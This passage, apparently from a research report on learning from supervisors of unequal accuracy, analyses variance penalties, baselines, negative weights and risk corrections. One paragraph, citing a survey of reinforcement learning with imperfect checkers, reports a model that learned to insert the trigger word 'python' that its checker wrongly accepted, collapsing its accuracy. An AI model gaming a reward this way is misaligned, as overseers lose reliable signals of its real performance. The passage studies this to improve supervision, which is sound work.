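A penalty that points towards a bad supervisor can do harm because real supervisors make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and a student can learn the systematic ones. A student cannot predict random mistakes on new questions, but it can still memorise them on its training examples.

If the three supervisors err independently, the 30% supervisor is the only one wrong on 21.6% of all questions. In ordinary training, copying one of these mistakes raises the total risk, because it lowers one risk and raises the other two. With the variance penalty, copying them can lower the objective. If a truthful student starts copying the worst supervisor's mistakes on 10% of all questions, its risks change from 10%, 20% and 30% to 20%, 30% and 20%. Their sum rises by 0.1, but their variance falls from 0.0067 to 0.0022. At β = 30, the V-REx objective therefore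 falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Copying on 5.6% of questions would lower it further, to 0.72.

Starting from the truthful student, copying a small number of these mistakes raises the sum of the risks by one unit for each unit copied, and lowers the variance by 2/15 of a unit. It therefore pays once β exceeds 15/2 = 7.5. Other effects begin at higher strengths:

| β | What begins at this strength |
|---|---|
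| 7.5 | Copying the worst supervisor's own mistakes lowers the objective |
| 15 | The weight on the best supervisor is negative |
| 22.5 | The imaginary supervisor is less accurate than the worst real one |
| 67.5 | Even random mistakes lower the objective |

Copying the worst supervisor becomes advantageous while all the weights are still positive. At β = 7.5, the affine weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the worst supervisor has as much weight as the other two together. Someone who checked only for negative weights would miss this.

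Above 67.5, if the student can make only random mistakes, its best error rate is (1 - 67.5/β)/2. That is 25% at β = 135 and 45% at β = 675. A student that outputs probabilities can equalise the risks just by being less confident. Suppose it gives probability q to the right answer on every question and trains on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label. Its risks under supervisors a and b then differ by

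(ρ_a - ρ_b) × log(q/(1 - q))

This is zero only when q is 50%. In a small example from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the method also leads the model to answer 50% for one type of input, where the chance of each label differs between two environments. When supervisors differ in accuracy, the chance of each label differs between them for every input.

These results also limit the hypothesis in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that the penalty undoes memorising. The worst supervisor's risk starts above the average, so memorising its mistakes initially brings the risks closer together.

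### Evidence from noisy environments

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, observed this kind of collapse in a reduced version of the coloured-digit task. One feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, and mostly disagreed at test time. Without added noise, V-REx with an unlimited penalty used only the stable feature, and its loss was 0.18 in every environment. When they added noise to both features, with a different mean and spread in each environment, V-REx set both coefficients to zero. It therefore gave the same answer to every input, and its loss rose to 0.50. Ordinary training still used the unreliable feature and had losses between 0.15 and 0.30.

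This isn't a direct test of unequal supervisors, because the noise was in the features, not the labels. But the cause of the failure is the same, since the right model had unequal risks and a useless one had equal risks. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) reports a related failure when some inputs have noisier labels than others, and it weights the examples before comparing risks to correct for this. That could help when environments contain different proportions of difficult inputs, but weighting questions wouldn't remove the gap between a supervisor who is wrong 30% of the time on every type of question and one who is wrong 10% of the time.

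However, Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx beat both ordinary training and IRM on simulated robot-control tasks where unequal noise arises naturally. They suggest that its benefits under other shifts outweighed the harm from noise. Those tasks contained misleading features that the penalty could discourage the model from using. Differences in accuracy between supervisors don't create such features on their own, so the result is only weak evidence for using V-REx here.

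### Whether a different penalty avoids the problem

Jin, Mu and colleagues replace the variance of the risks with the variance of a correlation, the average product of the label and the model's centred output. Noise that is independent of the label leaves this correlation unchanged, and in their noisy example the method matched the ideal model's loss of 0.18. Random label flips change it, because they multiply it by 1 - 2ρ_e. If labels of -1 and 1 are equally common, a truthful student's correlations with the three supervisors would be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the student would again incur a penalty.

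IRM looks more promising at first. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explicitly allows the amount of label noise to vary between environments, on the grounds that this does not affect the best prediction rule. According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), IRM needs only the average label for given features to be the same in every environment, whereas V-REx and similar methods need the whole distribution of those labels to be the same.

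Unbiased noise in numerical labels leaves the average label unchanged, but flipping labels changes it. When the right answer is "yes", the three supervisors say "yes" 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The best classifiers for the three supervisors give the same answers with different confidence, so no single classifier is optimal for all three, and IRM also penalises the truthful student. IRM doesn't require equal risks, though, which may explain why it handled unequal noise better in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, where the noise was numerical.

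### When the supervisors are equally accurate

The penalty works much better if all the supervisors have the same error rate but make different mistakes. Suppose each of three supervisors is wrong 20% of the time. A truthful student has a risk of 20% under each and gets no penalty. If the student copies mistakes that only one supervisor makes, on 10% of questions, its risks become 10%, 30% and 30%. At β = 30, the affine weights are about -0.56 on the copied supervisor and 0.78 on each of the others, so training undoes the copying. This is the favourable process that *Understanding Domain Generalization* hypothesises.

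With three supervisors, ordinary training already discourages this kind of copying, because two supervisors outvote the third. The penalty matters more with two supervisors, because copying either one's individual mistakes leaves the sum of the risks unchanged. The truthful student has a risk of 20% against each supervisor. If the student instead copies one supervisor on 10% of questions, the risks become 10% and 30%, and the penalty rises. But if it copies each supervisor on a different 5% of questions, both risks stay at 20%, although its true error is 10%. The penalty depends only on average risks, so no value of β can favor the truthful student over this one.

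More importantly, equally accurate supervisors provide no *quality axis*, a direction from a less accurate supervisor to a more accurate one. If every ρ_e is 20%, every set of affine weights gives an imaginary supervisor with a 20% error rate. The penalty may still help by keeping the student from adopting one supervisor's habits, but it cannot point toward a supervisor more accurate than those in the group.

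### Subtracting each supervisor's error rate

If unequal error rates cause the problem, the obvious repair is to subtract them before computing the penalty:

R_e - ρ_e = (1 - 2ρ_e)r

The result is an *excess risk*, the part of the risk above some baseline. When the student is truthful, the excess risk is zero for every supervisor, so the variance penalty is also zero. Copying the worst supervisor's individual mistakes no longer lowers the training objective, because it raises both the sum of the risks and their variance.

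The correction also turns the penalty around. If the student makes random mistakes on 10% of questions, its excess risks are 8%, 6% and 4% under the 10%, 20% and 30% supervisors. The best supervisor now has the highest excess risk and gets the most weight. At β = 30, the affine weights are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20, and the imaginary supervisor is wrong 17.3% of the time. This is better than the average supervisor but not better than the best. At β = 225, its error rate would be zero. The general formula is

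ρ_λ = mean of the ρ_e - (4βr/m) × variance of the ρ_e

The second term shrinks with r, so the extrapolation fades as the student improves.

MM-REx benefits even more. With supervisors at 10% and 30%, the excess risks are 0.8r and 0.4r, so the maximum is now at weights of 1.5 and -0.5. The objective is then 1.5 × 0.8r - 0.5 × 0.4r = r, which is the student's true error. This holds only while the student's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisors'. A student that copies equal numbers of the mistakes unique to each supervisor still has zero excess risk on both, so the loophole for two supervisors remains.

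Research on worst-case training has used excess risk for several years, often under the name *regret*. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of why. One dataset always contains the value 0.1, and the other contains 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must make the same prediction for both, either 0.3 or 0.6. The worst-case squared loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so worst-case training chooses 0.6, even though 0.3 is the better estimate of the two averages, 0.1 and 0.5. The noisy dataset determines this choice because its loss is high for either prediction. Subtracting the lowest loss that either prediction achieves on each dataset changes the worst case to 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so training chooses 0.3 instead.

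They also give an example where regret's baseline distorts the comparison between models instead of correcting it. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two datasets, and another has losses of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. The second model looks clearly preferable, but regret selects the first because a third model has zero loss on the first dataset, which makes any loss there look avoidable.

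Worst-case regret does not extrapolate on its own, either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, training for the worst case with baselines leads to a solution that some ordinary mixture of the environments could also give. Extrapolating would require combining the baselines with V-REx or with a version of MM-REx that allows negative weights.

### Where the baselines would come from

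The correction needs each supervisor's true error rate, which cannot be determined from the supervisor's labels alone. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of the labels as a baseline, as described in the previous section, but it did not work. It also would not distinguish between supervisors whose labels are randomly flipped at different rates. If the right answers are half "yes" and half "no", the labels stay half and half at any flip rate, so every supervisor would have the same baseline.

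Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*, estimate the baseline by training predictors. For each environment, they train one predictor on all the other environments and another on that environment alone, using the same learned features. The regret is the difference between the two predictors' losses on that environment. In one test, models trained on molecules of up to seven atoms were tested on predicting the properties of molecules with nine. The method reduced the error by 7 to 10% on six of twelve properties. The labels in this test were properties of the molecules themselves, so a predictor that fitted an environment's labels well was a sensible standard.

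When each supervisor is treated as an environment, the predictor that best fits a supervisor's labels imitates that supervisor, including any mistakes it can learn. Suppose one supervisor is a person who makes random slips on 10% of questions, and the other is a keyword rule that is wrong on 30%. A model can't predict the slips, so the person's baseline is 10%, but it can learn the rule perfectly, so the rule's baseline is zero. A truthful student then has a regret of zero under the person and 30% under the rule. The correction widens the gap from 20 points to 30, and the penalty still pushes toward the rule. This happens because fitted baselines remove unpredictable noise but leave in the predictable mistakes, which a student is most likely to copy.

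More careful estimation does not solve this. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, work with groups of patients who have had different medical tests, which makes some groups harder to predict than others. They estimate the lowest achievable loss for each group by nested cross-validation, using inner splits to choose the type of model and outer splits to measure its loss on patients not used in that choice. This prevents overoptimistic baselines, but if the labels came from different supervisors, it would still measure how well a model can predict each supervisor's answers.

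In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) search for groups of inputs on which the model's errors do not average out to zero. Unbiased noise does average out, so they need neither the noise level nor a separate baseline for each dataset. They also show that, under squared loss, minimising the worst-case regret is the same as minimising the model's worst-case distance from the true average label for each input, relative to the best that type of model can do. If a supervisor makes systematic mistakes, however, that average label is the supervisor's usual answer, which may be wrong.

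Konti and colleagues prove that errors in the baselines affect the solution only through their spread, which makes the task easier. The same is true of a variance penalty, since subtracting the same amount from every risk leaves the variance unchanged. Estimating every error rate five points too low therefore does no harm. But suppose the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the estimates are 12%, 20% and 28%. The truthful student's corrected risks are then -2%, 0% and 2%, and copying the worst supervisor lowers the training objective once β exceeds 37.5, compared with 7.5 for no correction. If the estimates are 8%, 20% and 32%, the penalty points toward the best supervisor instead, and copying that supervisor's individual mistakes lowers the objective once β exceeds 37.5.

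Konti and colleagues lower each baseline by a margin for uncertainty, which is wider for groups with fewer patients. The same adjustment for supervisors would raise the excess risk of whoever supplied the fewest labels, and so give that supervisor more weight for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Estimating the baselines from the same number of labels per supervisor would reduce the problem.

Reliable error rates must therefore come from outside the labels being corrected, such as from a small set of clean labels. But anyone who has these error rates can also choose the affine weights directly, without a variance penalty. With fixed weights, baselines don't need to be subtracted, because a constant does not change the gradient. The extrapolation toward a better supervisor also does not weaken as the student improves.

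## Choosing weights that point toward a more accurate supervisor

Someone who knows the supervisors' error rates would naturally choose weights that point toward an imaginary supervisor that makes no mistakes. If the mistakes are random, a simple formula gives the right weights, but a student rarely needs them. Negative weights could help when the mistakes are systematic, but in that case the error rates alone don't determine the weights.

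### Weights that cancel random errors

Let ρ_1 be the error rate of the better supervisor and ρ_2 that of the worse one. If the weights sum to one and the weighted error rate is zero, they must be

weight on the better supervisor = ρ_2 / (ρ_2 - ρ_1)

weight on the worse supervisor = -ρ_1 / (ρ_2 - ρ_1)

For error rates of 10% and 30%, this gives weights of 1.5 and -0.5, an overshoot of 0.5. If both supervisors flip labels at random, the weighted risk with these weights equals the student's true error.

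The cost is sampling noise. Suppose the student is truthful and each supervisor independently labels n questions. The student disagrees with the better supervisor on 10% of questions, so the measured risk has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9/n = 0.09/n. For the worse supervisor it is 0.21/n. A weight multiplies the variance by its square, so a negative weight adds noise just as a positive one does:

1.5² × 0.09/n + 0.5² × 0.21/n = 0.255/n

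The noise grows quickly as the supervisors' error rates get closer. For error rates of 10% and 12%, the weights are 6 and -5, and the variance is 5.88/n. With 1,000 labels from each supervisor, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the better supervisor's risk alone.

There are more efficient ways to remove the same bias. If a supervisor's labels are flipped at random with probability ρ, a student with true error r has risk ρ + (1 - 2ρ)r. Anyone who knows ρ can therefore recover r from one supervisor by subtracting ρ from the risk and dividing by 1 - 2ρ. Doing this for both supervisors and averaging the results, with more weight on the less noisy one, works even better.

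| Estimate of the student's true error | Variance × n, rates 10% and 30% | Variance × n, rates 10% and 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling weights, one of them negative | 0.255 | 5.88 |
| Better supervisor alone, corrected | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Both supervisors corrected, then averaged | 0.127 | 0.079 |

In the last row, both corrected estimates have positive weights. So when errors are random and their rates are known, the worse supervisor adds information, and pushing away from it wastes labels.

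Adding a third supervisor barely reduces the variance when the weights are chosen to cancel the supervisors' errors. In *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026) look for the weighted sum with the lowest variance among those with the same expected value. They study learning from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples, but the same calculation applies here. For supervisors with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the cancelling weights with the lowest variance are about 1.47, 0.06 and -0.53, so the middle supervisor gets almost no weight, and the variance is 0.254/n.

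### Why random errors rarely need cancelling

With enough data, random errors by the supervisor need not make the student less accurate. As long as the supervisor's error rate ρ is below 50%, the student with the lowest true error also has the lowest risk. A noisier supervisor only weakens the signal, by the factor 1 - 2ρ.

Experiments on reasoning models mostly agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which an imperfect automatic checker rewards a language model for correct answers. In theory, random mistakes by the checker scale the learning signal by one minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections, or 1 - 2ρ when both rates equal ρ. One of the studies reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without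 reversals.

This tolerance has limits. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when just 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In a study of code generation, wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections when the formula gave both the same signal strength.

Systematic errors can do far more damage even at a lower rate, because the student can learn them. In an arithmetic task that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger word "python". The model learned to produce it, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

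Errors can be systematic without any such trigger. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 10% of questions, and a supervisor misses 60% of those but is always right when the answer is "no", so it is wrong on only 6% of all questions. Because it labels most of the "yes" questions "no", a student with unlimited data learns to say "no" every time and is wrong on 10%. More labels from the same supervisor cannot fix this, but extrapolation might if a worse supervisor misses even more of the "yes" answers.

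Another method handles random errors without negative weights. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (Chou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes two corrections that Patrini and colleagues proposed in 2017. "Backward" correction changes the loss, which generally introduces negative terms. "Forward" correction changes the student's prediction instead. If the student gives probability q to "yes" and the supervisor flips 10% of labels, the training loss compares the supervisor's label with 0.9q + 0.1(1 - q), the probability that the supervisor says "yes". Forward correction performed better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments, and it extends easily to several supervisors with different error rates.

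### Three groups of questions

Suppose two supervisors answer yes-or-no questions of three kinds. With an overshoot of α, the weights are 1 + α on the better supervisor and -α on the worse one.

| Group | Share of questions | Better supervisor is right | Worse supervisor is right | Weighted share of right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0.40 + 0.20α |
| B | 5% | 55% | 70% | 0.55 - 0.15α |
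| C | 85% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The student can tell the groups apart but not which labels within a group are wrong, so for each group it learns the answer with the larger weighted share. It gets group A right when 0.40 + 0.20α > 0.5, which means α > 0.5. It gets group B wrong when 0.55 - 0.15α < 0.5, which means α > 0.33.

| Overshoot α | Group A | Group B | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
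| 0 | wrong | right | 10% |
| 0.25 | wrong | right | 10% |
| 0.4 | wrong | wrong | 15% |
| 0.6 | right | wrong | 5% |
| 1 | right | wrong | 5% |

The better supervisor is wrong on 8.25% of all questions and the worse one on 9.5%. With no overshoot, the student does worse than both, because it turns the better supervisor's 60% chance of a mistake in group A into a certainty. With an overshoot of 1, it beats both. Between 0 and 1, the student's error rises before it falls, so someone who tried only 0.4 would conclude that extrapolation does harm.

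Extrapolation corrects the answers to a group of questions when the supervisor that is better overall is usually wrong on them but the worse one is wrong even more often. It makes the answers wrong when the better supervisor is usually right but the worse one is right more often. It changes nothing where the supervisors are equally accurate, so it cannot remove errors common to all of them.

A large gap in overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose that in group A the better supervisor were right 90% of the time and the worse one 60%. Their overall error rates would be 3.25% and 5.5%, a wider gap than before. But a student that learned from the better supervisor would already get every group right, and an overshoot of 1 would raise its error from zero to 5% by making it get group B wrong.

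With error rates of 8.25% and 9.5%, the rule for cancelling random errors gives an overshoot of α = 6.6, which would make the weighted share of right labels 172% in group A and -44% in group B. The student's answers would be the same as at an overshoot of 1, but under log loss the student could lower its training loss without limit by becoming ever more confident, even with unlimited data. In this example, that problem arises once α exceeds 3, because the share in group A is then above 100%.

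### Counting only the errors that the student inherits

For numerical labels and squared loss, the best overshoot has a formula. If u_1 and u_2 are the errors of the better and the worse supervisor on a question, the combined error is u_1 + α(u_1 - u_2). Its average square is lowest at

α = average of u_1(u_2 - u_1) / average of (u_2 - u_1)²

This is positive only if the average product of the two errors is larger than the average square of the better supervisor's error. If both errors average zero, their correlation must exceed the better supervisor's typical error divided by the other's. A supervisor whose errors are twice as large as the other's should get a negative weight only if the correlation is above 0.5. When the errors are unrelated, the best weights are those of an ordinary mixture.

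But the errors used in the formula should be those that remain after the student has learned from the labels. Suppose the two supervisors who overestimate every quantity by 2 and by 4 also make independent random errors with a variance of 9. The average product of their errors is 8 and the average square of the better supervisor's error is 13, so the formula gives α = (8 - 13)/22 = -0.23, or weights of about 0.77 and 0.23. A student that averages out the random part would be left with an error of 2.45, more than the 2 it would inherit by learning from the better supervisor alone. Applying the formula to only the systematic errors gives α = 4/4 = 1 and leaves that student with no error.

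Li and Cai prove that, for the linear students in their theory, weights based on the supervisors' raw errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weights. They measure this by how much error the weights add beyond what the student would have had with correct labels. In one of their synthetic experiments, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no structure and only 0.34 when they did. They leave open how often this happens with real supervisors.

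With two supervisors, though, only α is unknown, and it can be estimated by comparing a few candidate students on clean labels. Li and Cai show that the expected loss from choosing α imperfectly shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of clean labels. With more supervisors, this loss also grows with the number of independent differences between the students they would produce, which is at most one less than the number of supervisors.

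### Learning from two unlabelled sets

The closest well-studied method to this kind of training is *unlabelled-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier on two sets of examples without individual labels, using only the proportion of positive examples in each set. *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses proportions such as 60% and 40%.

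No mixture of those two sets is more than 60% positive. But weights of 3 and -2 give 3 × 60% - 2 × 40% = 100%, a purely positive set. Weights of -2 and 3 give a purely negative one. If the sets have proportions θ and θ′, the weights for the positive set are

(1 - θ′)/(θ - θ′) and -(1 - θ)/(θ - θ′)

These are affine weights on datasets, and they recover the risk that the classifier would have on correctly labelled data. In the example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives overall, the full risk is

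1.5 × loss on the first set if every label were "positive"

- 1.0 × loss on the second set if every label were "positive"

+ 1.5 × loss on the second set if every label were "negative"

- 1.0 × loss on the first set if every label were "negative"

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* that learning from noisy labels is a special case of unlabeled-unlabeled learning. The two sets are the examples a supervisor has marked "yes" and those marked "no", and both contain some mistakes. For a supervisor who flips 10% of balanced labels, the weights are 1.125 and -0.125.

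The method has the same weakness as the cancelling weights, since it divides by a difference that may be small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* that the sampling error can grow in proportion to 1/(θ - θ′). In their tests on handwritten digits, accuracy was close to chance when the difference was below 0.05.

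It also assumes that the positive examples in one set resemble those in the other, and likewise for the negative examples, which supervisors' labels usually don't satisfy. A supervisor who mislabels certain kinds of questions violates this assumption, because those kinds then make up too much of one set. The results on unlabelled sets are therefore good evidence about how negative weights behave in training, but little evidence about whether those weights remove systematic mistakes.

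### How a flexible student exploits a negative weight

The negative terms cause problems when the student can memorise individual examples. The true risk is never negative, but its estimate from a finite sample can be, because the estimate subtracts one average from another. A flexible student can make the subtracted average very large by answering just those examples badly.

Take a yes-or-no question on which the two supervisors disagree, and let q be the probability that the student gives to the better supervisor's answer. With log loss and weights of 1 + α and -α, the loss on this question is

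-(1 + α) log q + α log(1 - q)

As q approaches one, the first term goes to zero and the second goes to minus infinity. So for any positive α, a student that can memorise its labels can lower the training loss without limit by copying the better supervisor with growing confidence. It then gives the same answers to the training questions as it would have learned with no overshoot.

The result is worse if the supervisors label different questions, because each question labelled only by the worse supervisor has a negative weight. The student then gains by contradicting that supervisor's label, even when the label is right. In the example with three groups, extrapolation works only because the student has to give the same answer to every question in a group. A large model that treats every question separately would lose the benefit.

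Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, observed this problem when learning from positive and unlabelled examples. They note that the training risk can diverge to minus infinity if the model is flexible enough and the loss has no upper limit, as with the squared, hinge and logistic losses. A bounded loss prevents this divergence, but the model can still overfit, as it did with the sigmoid loss, which cannot exceed one.

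Lu and colleagues compared several methods on telling even handwritten digits from odd ones. The sets were 60% and 40% positive, and training ran for 200 passes through the data. These are the accuracies at the end:

| Method | Linear model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Treating each set as one class | 84.6% | 59.9% |
| Negative terms, no correction | 87.2% | 53.3% |
| Negative terms, absolute value | 87.3% | 78.5% |
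| Negative terms, floor at zero | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| Negative terms, adjustable slope | 87.3% | 90.3% |

Without a correction, the deep network reached about 91% accuracy early in training and then lost nearly 38 points. In several image tasks, test error began to rise at about the time the training risk became negative. Standard remedies such as dropout and weight decay did not prevent this rise. The linear model lost little accuracy because it cannot memorise many individual examples.

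The top row complicates the claim that random errors need no cancelling. Treating each set as one class means training on labels with 40% random errors, which should work well with unlimited data. But the deep network memorised the errors and finished at 59.9%, while the best corrected method reached 90.3%. Cancelling weights can help against random errors when data are limited, if something limits the memorising. The correction probably accounts for much of the gain, because it stops the network from fitting the labels more closely than their known error rate allows.

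Chou and colleagues attribute the overfitting to each training example having a single fixed label. In their experiments, each label named a class to which the example did not belong. The training risk fell far below zero when the labels were fixed, but it fluctuated without staying negative when they drew a new label for every example on each pass through the data. If the supervisors are models whose answers vary, sampling new answers on each pass should also help, though it would not help if a supervisor always repeats its mistake.

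They also distinguish between using such a weighted risk to train a model and using it to evaluate one. For a fixed model, a larger sample makes the estimate reliable. During training, the model adapts to the particular labels in the sample, so the estimate drifts from the true risk. Negative weights are therefore much safer for comparing finished students on new questions than for training them.

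### Corrections for negative risk

The usual remedy uses the fact that part of the true risk cannot be negative. Kiryo and colleagues replace the estimate of that part with zero whenever it is negative. In practice, they also reverse the training step on batches where the estimate is too low, so that the model partly unlearns them.

Lu and colleagues argue that a floor at zero discards useful information. They propose a family of functions that leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into a penalty whose slope the user can choose. The absolute value belongs to this family. They apply the correction separately to the positive and the negative class, because a positive value in one could otherwise offset a negative value in the other. The corrected risk is biased upward, but the bias shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

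Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps this approach. *A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision* (2025) uses both the floor and the absolute value, and *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) treats them as two ends of one family. *Learning from Uncertain Similarity and Unlabeled Data* (2025) argues that a floor does not reduce overfitting enough because it ignores negative risks instead of undoing them. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) still uses a risk correction to reduce overfitting in deep models, and Kumagai and colleagues describe the absolute value as a common choice.

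The benefit depends on the data and the model. Hirose and colleagues compared otherwise identical runs with and without their correction. On tabular data, the correction raised or lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. On a ten-class image task with 20 to 150 labels per class, it raised accuracy by about three points. The largest gain was 6.2 points, from 74.9% to 81.1%, on handwritten digits when some classes had very few labels.

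The right floor is less obvious for supervisors. With the weights that cancel random errors, the weighted risk equals the student's true error, so the floor should be zero. But zero is the wrong floor if the errors are systematic. In the example with three groups and an overshoot of 1, a student can't get the weighted risk below 6% without memorising, so a floor at zero would not take effect until the student had overfitted by six points.

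Zhang and colleagues avoid subtraction by calculating the loss a perfect classifier would have on each set and penalising any deviation from it, above or below. On a set that is 60% positive, for example, a perfect classifier disagrees with the label "positive" on 40% of examples. Their method usually matched or beat the older corrections, though the older ones did better in several settings. Its largest gains came at some of the less favourable proportions.

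The same idea could apply to supervisors whose error rates are known. A student that gets everything right should disagree with each supervisor as often as that supervisor is wrong. In the example with three groups, those rates are 8.25% and 9.5%. The student trained with an overshoot of 1 disagrees with the supervisors on 8.75% and 11.5% of questions, so this method would prefer a fully correct student over it. But a student that is wrong on all of group B, three-eighths of group A and 0.3% of group C also matches both rates, despite a true error of 9%. Two error rates are not enough to identify the right answers to three groups of questions, so the method would need separate error rates for different kinds of questions.

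### Reversing the V-REx penalty

Since the V-REx penalty pushes a student toward the worst supervisor, it is tempting to reverse its sign and reward unequal risks:

reversed V-REx = R_1 + … + R_m - β × variance of the risks

Near a truthful student, the reversed penalty works as intended. With supervisor error rates of 10% and 30% and β = 20, the affine weights are 1.5 and -0.5, the same as the cancelling weights. When all errors are random, a student that does better than chance still lowers the objective by making fewer of them. However, the reversed penalty appears to be untested, and there are good reasons to expect it to be unstable.

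The main one is that the variance grows with the square of the gap between the risks, while the sum of the risks grows only in proportion to it. Suppose the student's log loss is 0.3 under one supervisor and L under the other. At β = 20, the objective is

0.3 + L - 5(L - 0.3)²

This is about -1.2 when L is 1 and about -460 when L is 10. If the loss has no upper limit, the student can always improve its score by doing even worse under one supervisor, for any β above zero. In ordinary V-REx, the penalty weakens as the risks approach each other, but under the reversed penalty a wider gap makes the weights more extreme, which widens the gap further.

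A bounded loss would stop the objective from falling forever, but the penalty still wouldn't identify the better supervisor. If the supervisors label the same questions and err independently, they disagree on 34% of them. A student that memorises either supervisor's labels has a risk of 0% against that supervisor and 34% against the other. The objective is about -0.24 in both cases, compared with 0.20 for the truthful student. The student ends up copying whichever supervisor it agrees with more at the start, which may well be the worse one if that supervisor's labels follow a simple rule that the student learns quickly.

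Replacing the variance with the standard deviation, as in risk variance penalization, makes the weights constant. With two supervisors and a reversed penalty that subtracts κ = 2 times the standard deviation from the mean risk, the weights are 1.5 on the lower risk and -0.5 on the higher. This removes the feedback between the gap and the weights, but the weights still swap if the worse supervisor's risk becomes lower. Assigning 1.5 and -0.5 to named supervisors prevents the swap and requires no more knowledge than choosing κ sensibly. The training loss can still fall without limit, so fixed weights also need a bounded loss or a correction.

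## Measuring the supervisors and finding what their disagreements hide

Weights of 1.5 and -0.5 help only when the 1.5 goes to the better supervisor and the worse one makes the same kinds of mistakes more often. Choosing weights therefore requires knowing which supervisor is better, and on which questions. The supervisors' own answers can help with this, but they can't be used to detect mistakes that all the supervisors share.

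### The error that extrapolation leaves behind

Think of a supervisor's judgement as a sum:

judgement = truth + shared error + reducible error

The shared error is the error that every available supervisor makes to the same degree. The reducible error shrinks as supervisors get better. Suppose the truth is 10, the shared error is 1 and the reducible errors are 2 and 4, so the supervisors answer 13 and 15. Weights of 2 and -1 give 2 × 13 - 15 = 11. The reducible errors cancel, since 2 × 2 - 4 = 0, but the whole shared error remains because the weights sum to one.

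Extrapolating further helps only if the shared error usually has the same sign as the reducible one, because the same weights must be used for every question. Weights of 2.5 and -1.5 would give exactly 10 here. But if the shared error on another question is -1, the supervisors answer 11 and 13, and those weights give 8, while weights of 2 and -1 give 9.

Yes-or-no labels behave similarly. Suppose two supervisors share a misconception that gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions, and then flip 10% and 30% of their labels at random. Their true error rates are 18% and 34%. Weights of 1.5 and -0.5 give an imaginary supervisor with an error rate of 1.5 × 18% - 0.5 × 34% = 10%, which is the error from the misconception alone, without the random flips.

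Someone who knew only the true error rates might apply the formula for cancelling random errors and get weights of about 2.1 and -1.1. The weighted error rate would then be zero, but the student would still be wrong on the 10% of questions where the misconception applies. On those questions, the better supervisor is right 10% of the time and the worse one 30%, because the worse one has more random flips that undo the misconception. Extrapolation therefore makes the student more certain of the wrong answer.

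*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes noisy supervisors, whose errors average out, from biased ones. It proves that in its linear model, a student simply trained on a biased supervisor's labels keeps that bias however many labels it gets.

Their remedy relies on the stronger model's existing knowledge. In one example, the small model Falcon-7B, answering in the voice of a pirate, named the wrong actor as the star of a film. Given other pirate-style answers as examples, GPT-3.5 used the same style but named the right actor. The remedy can remove an error that all the supervisors share, but only if the student's original model doesn't share it too.

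### Ways to order the supervisors

There are several ways to establish a quality axis, and each rests on a different assumption:

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Compare models of different sizes | The smaller model makes the larger one's mistakes, only more often |
| Give a human judge more time or tools | Extra effort keeps moving judgements toward the truth |
| Degrade one supervisor on purpose | The added mistakes resemble the natural ones |
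| Compare the supervisors' answers | Supervisors make their mistakes independently |
| Use clean labels | The labels are correct and cover the questions that matter |

Model size is the easiest of these to measure, and preference training already uses it as a stand-in for quality. Larger models are usually more accurate, but extrapolation also requires the smaller model to do worse on the questions the larger one gets wrong.

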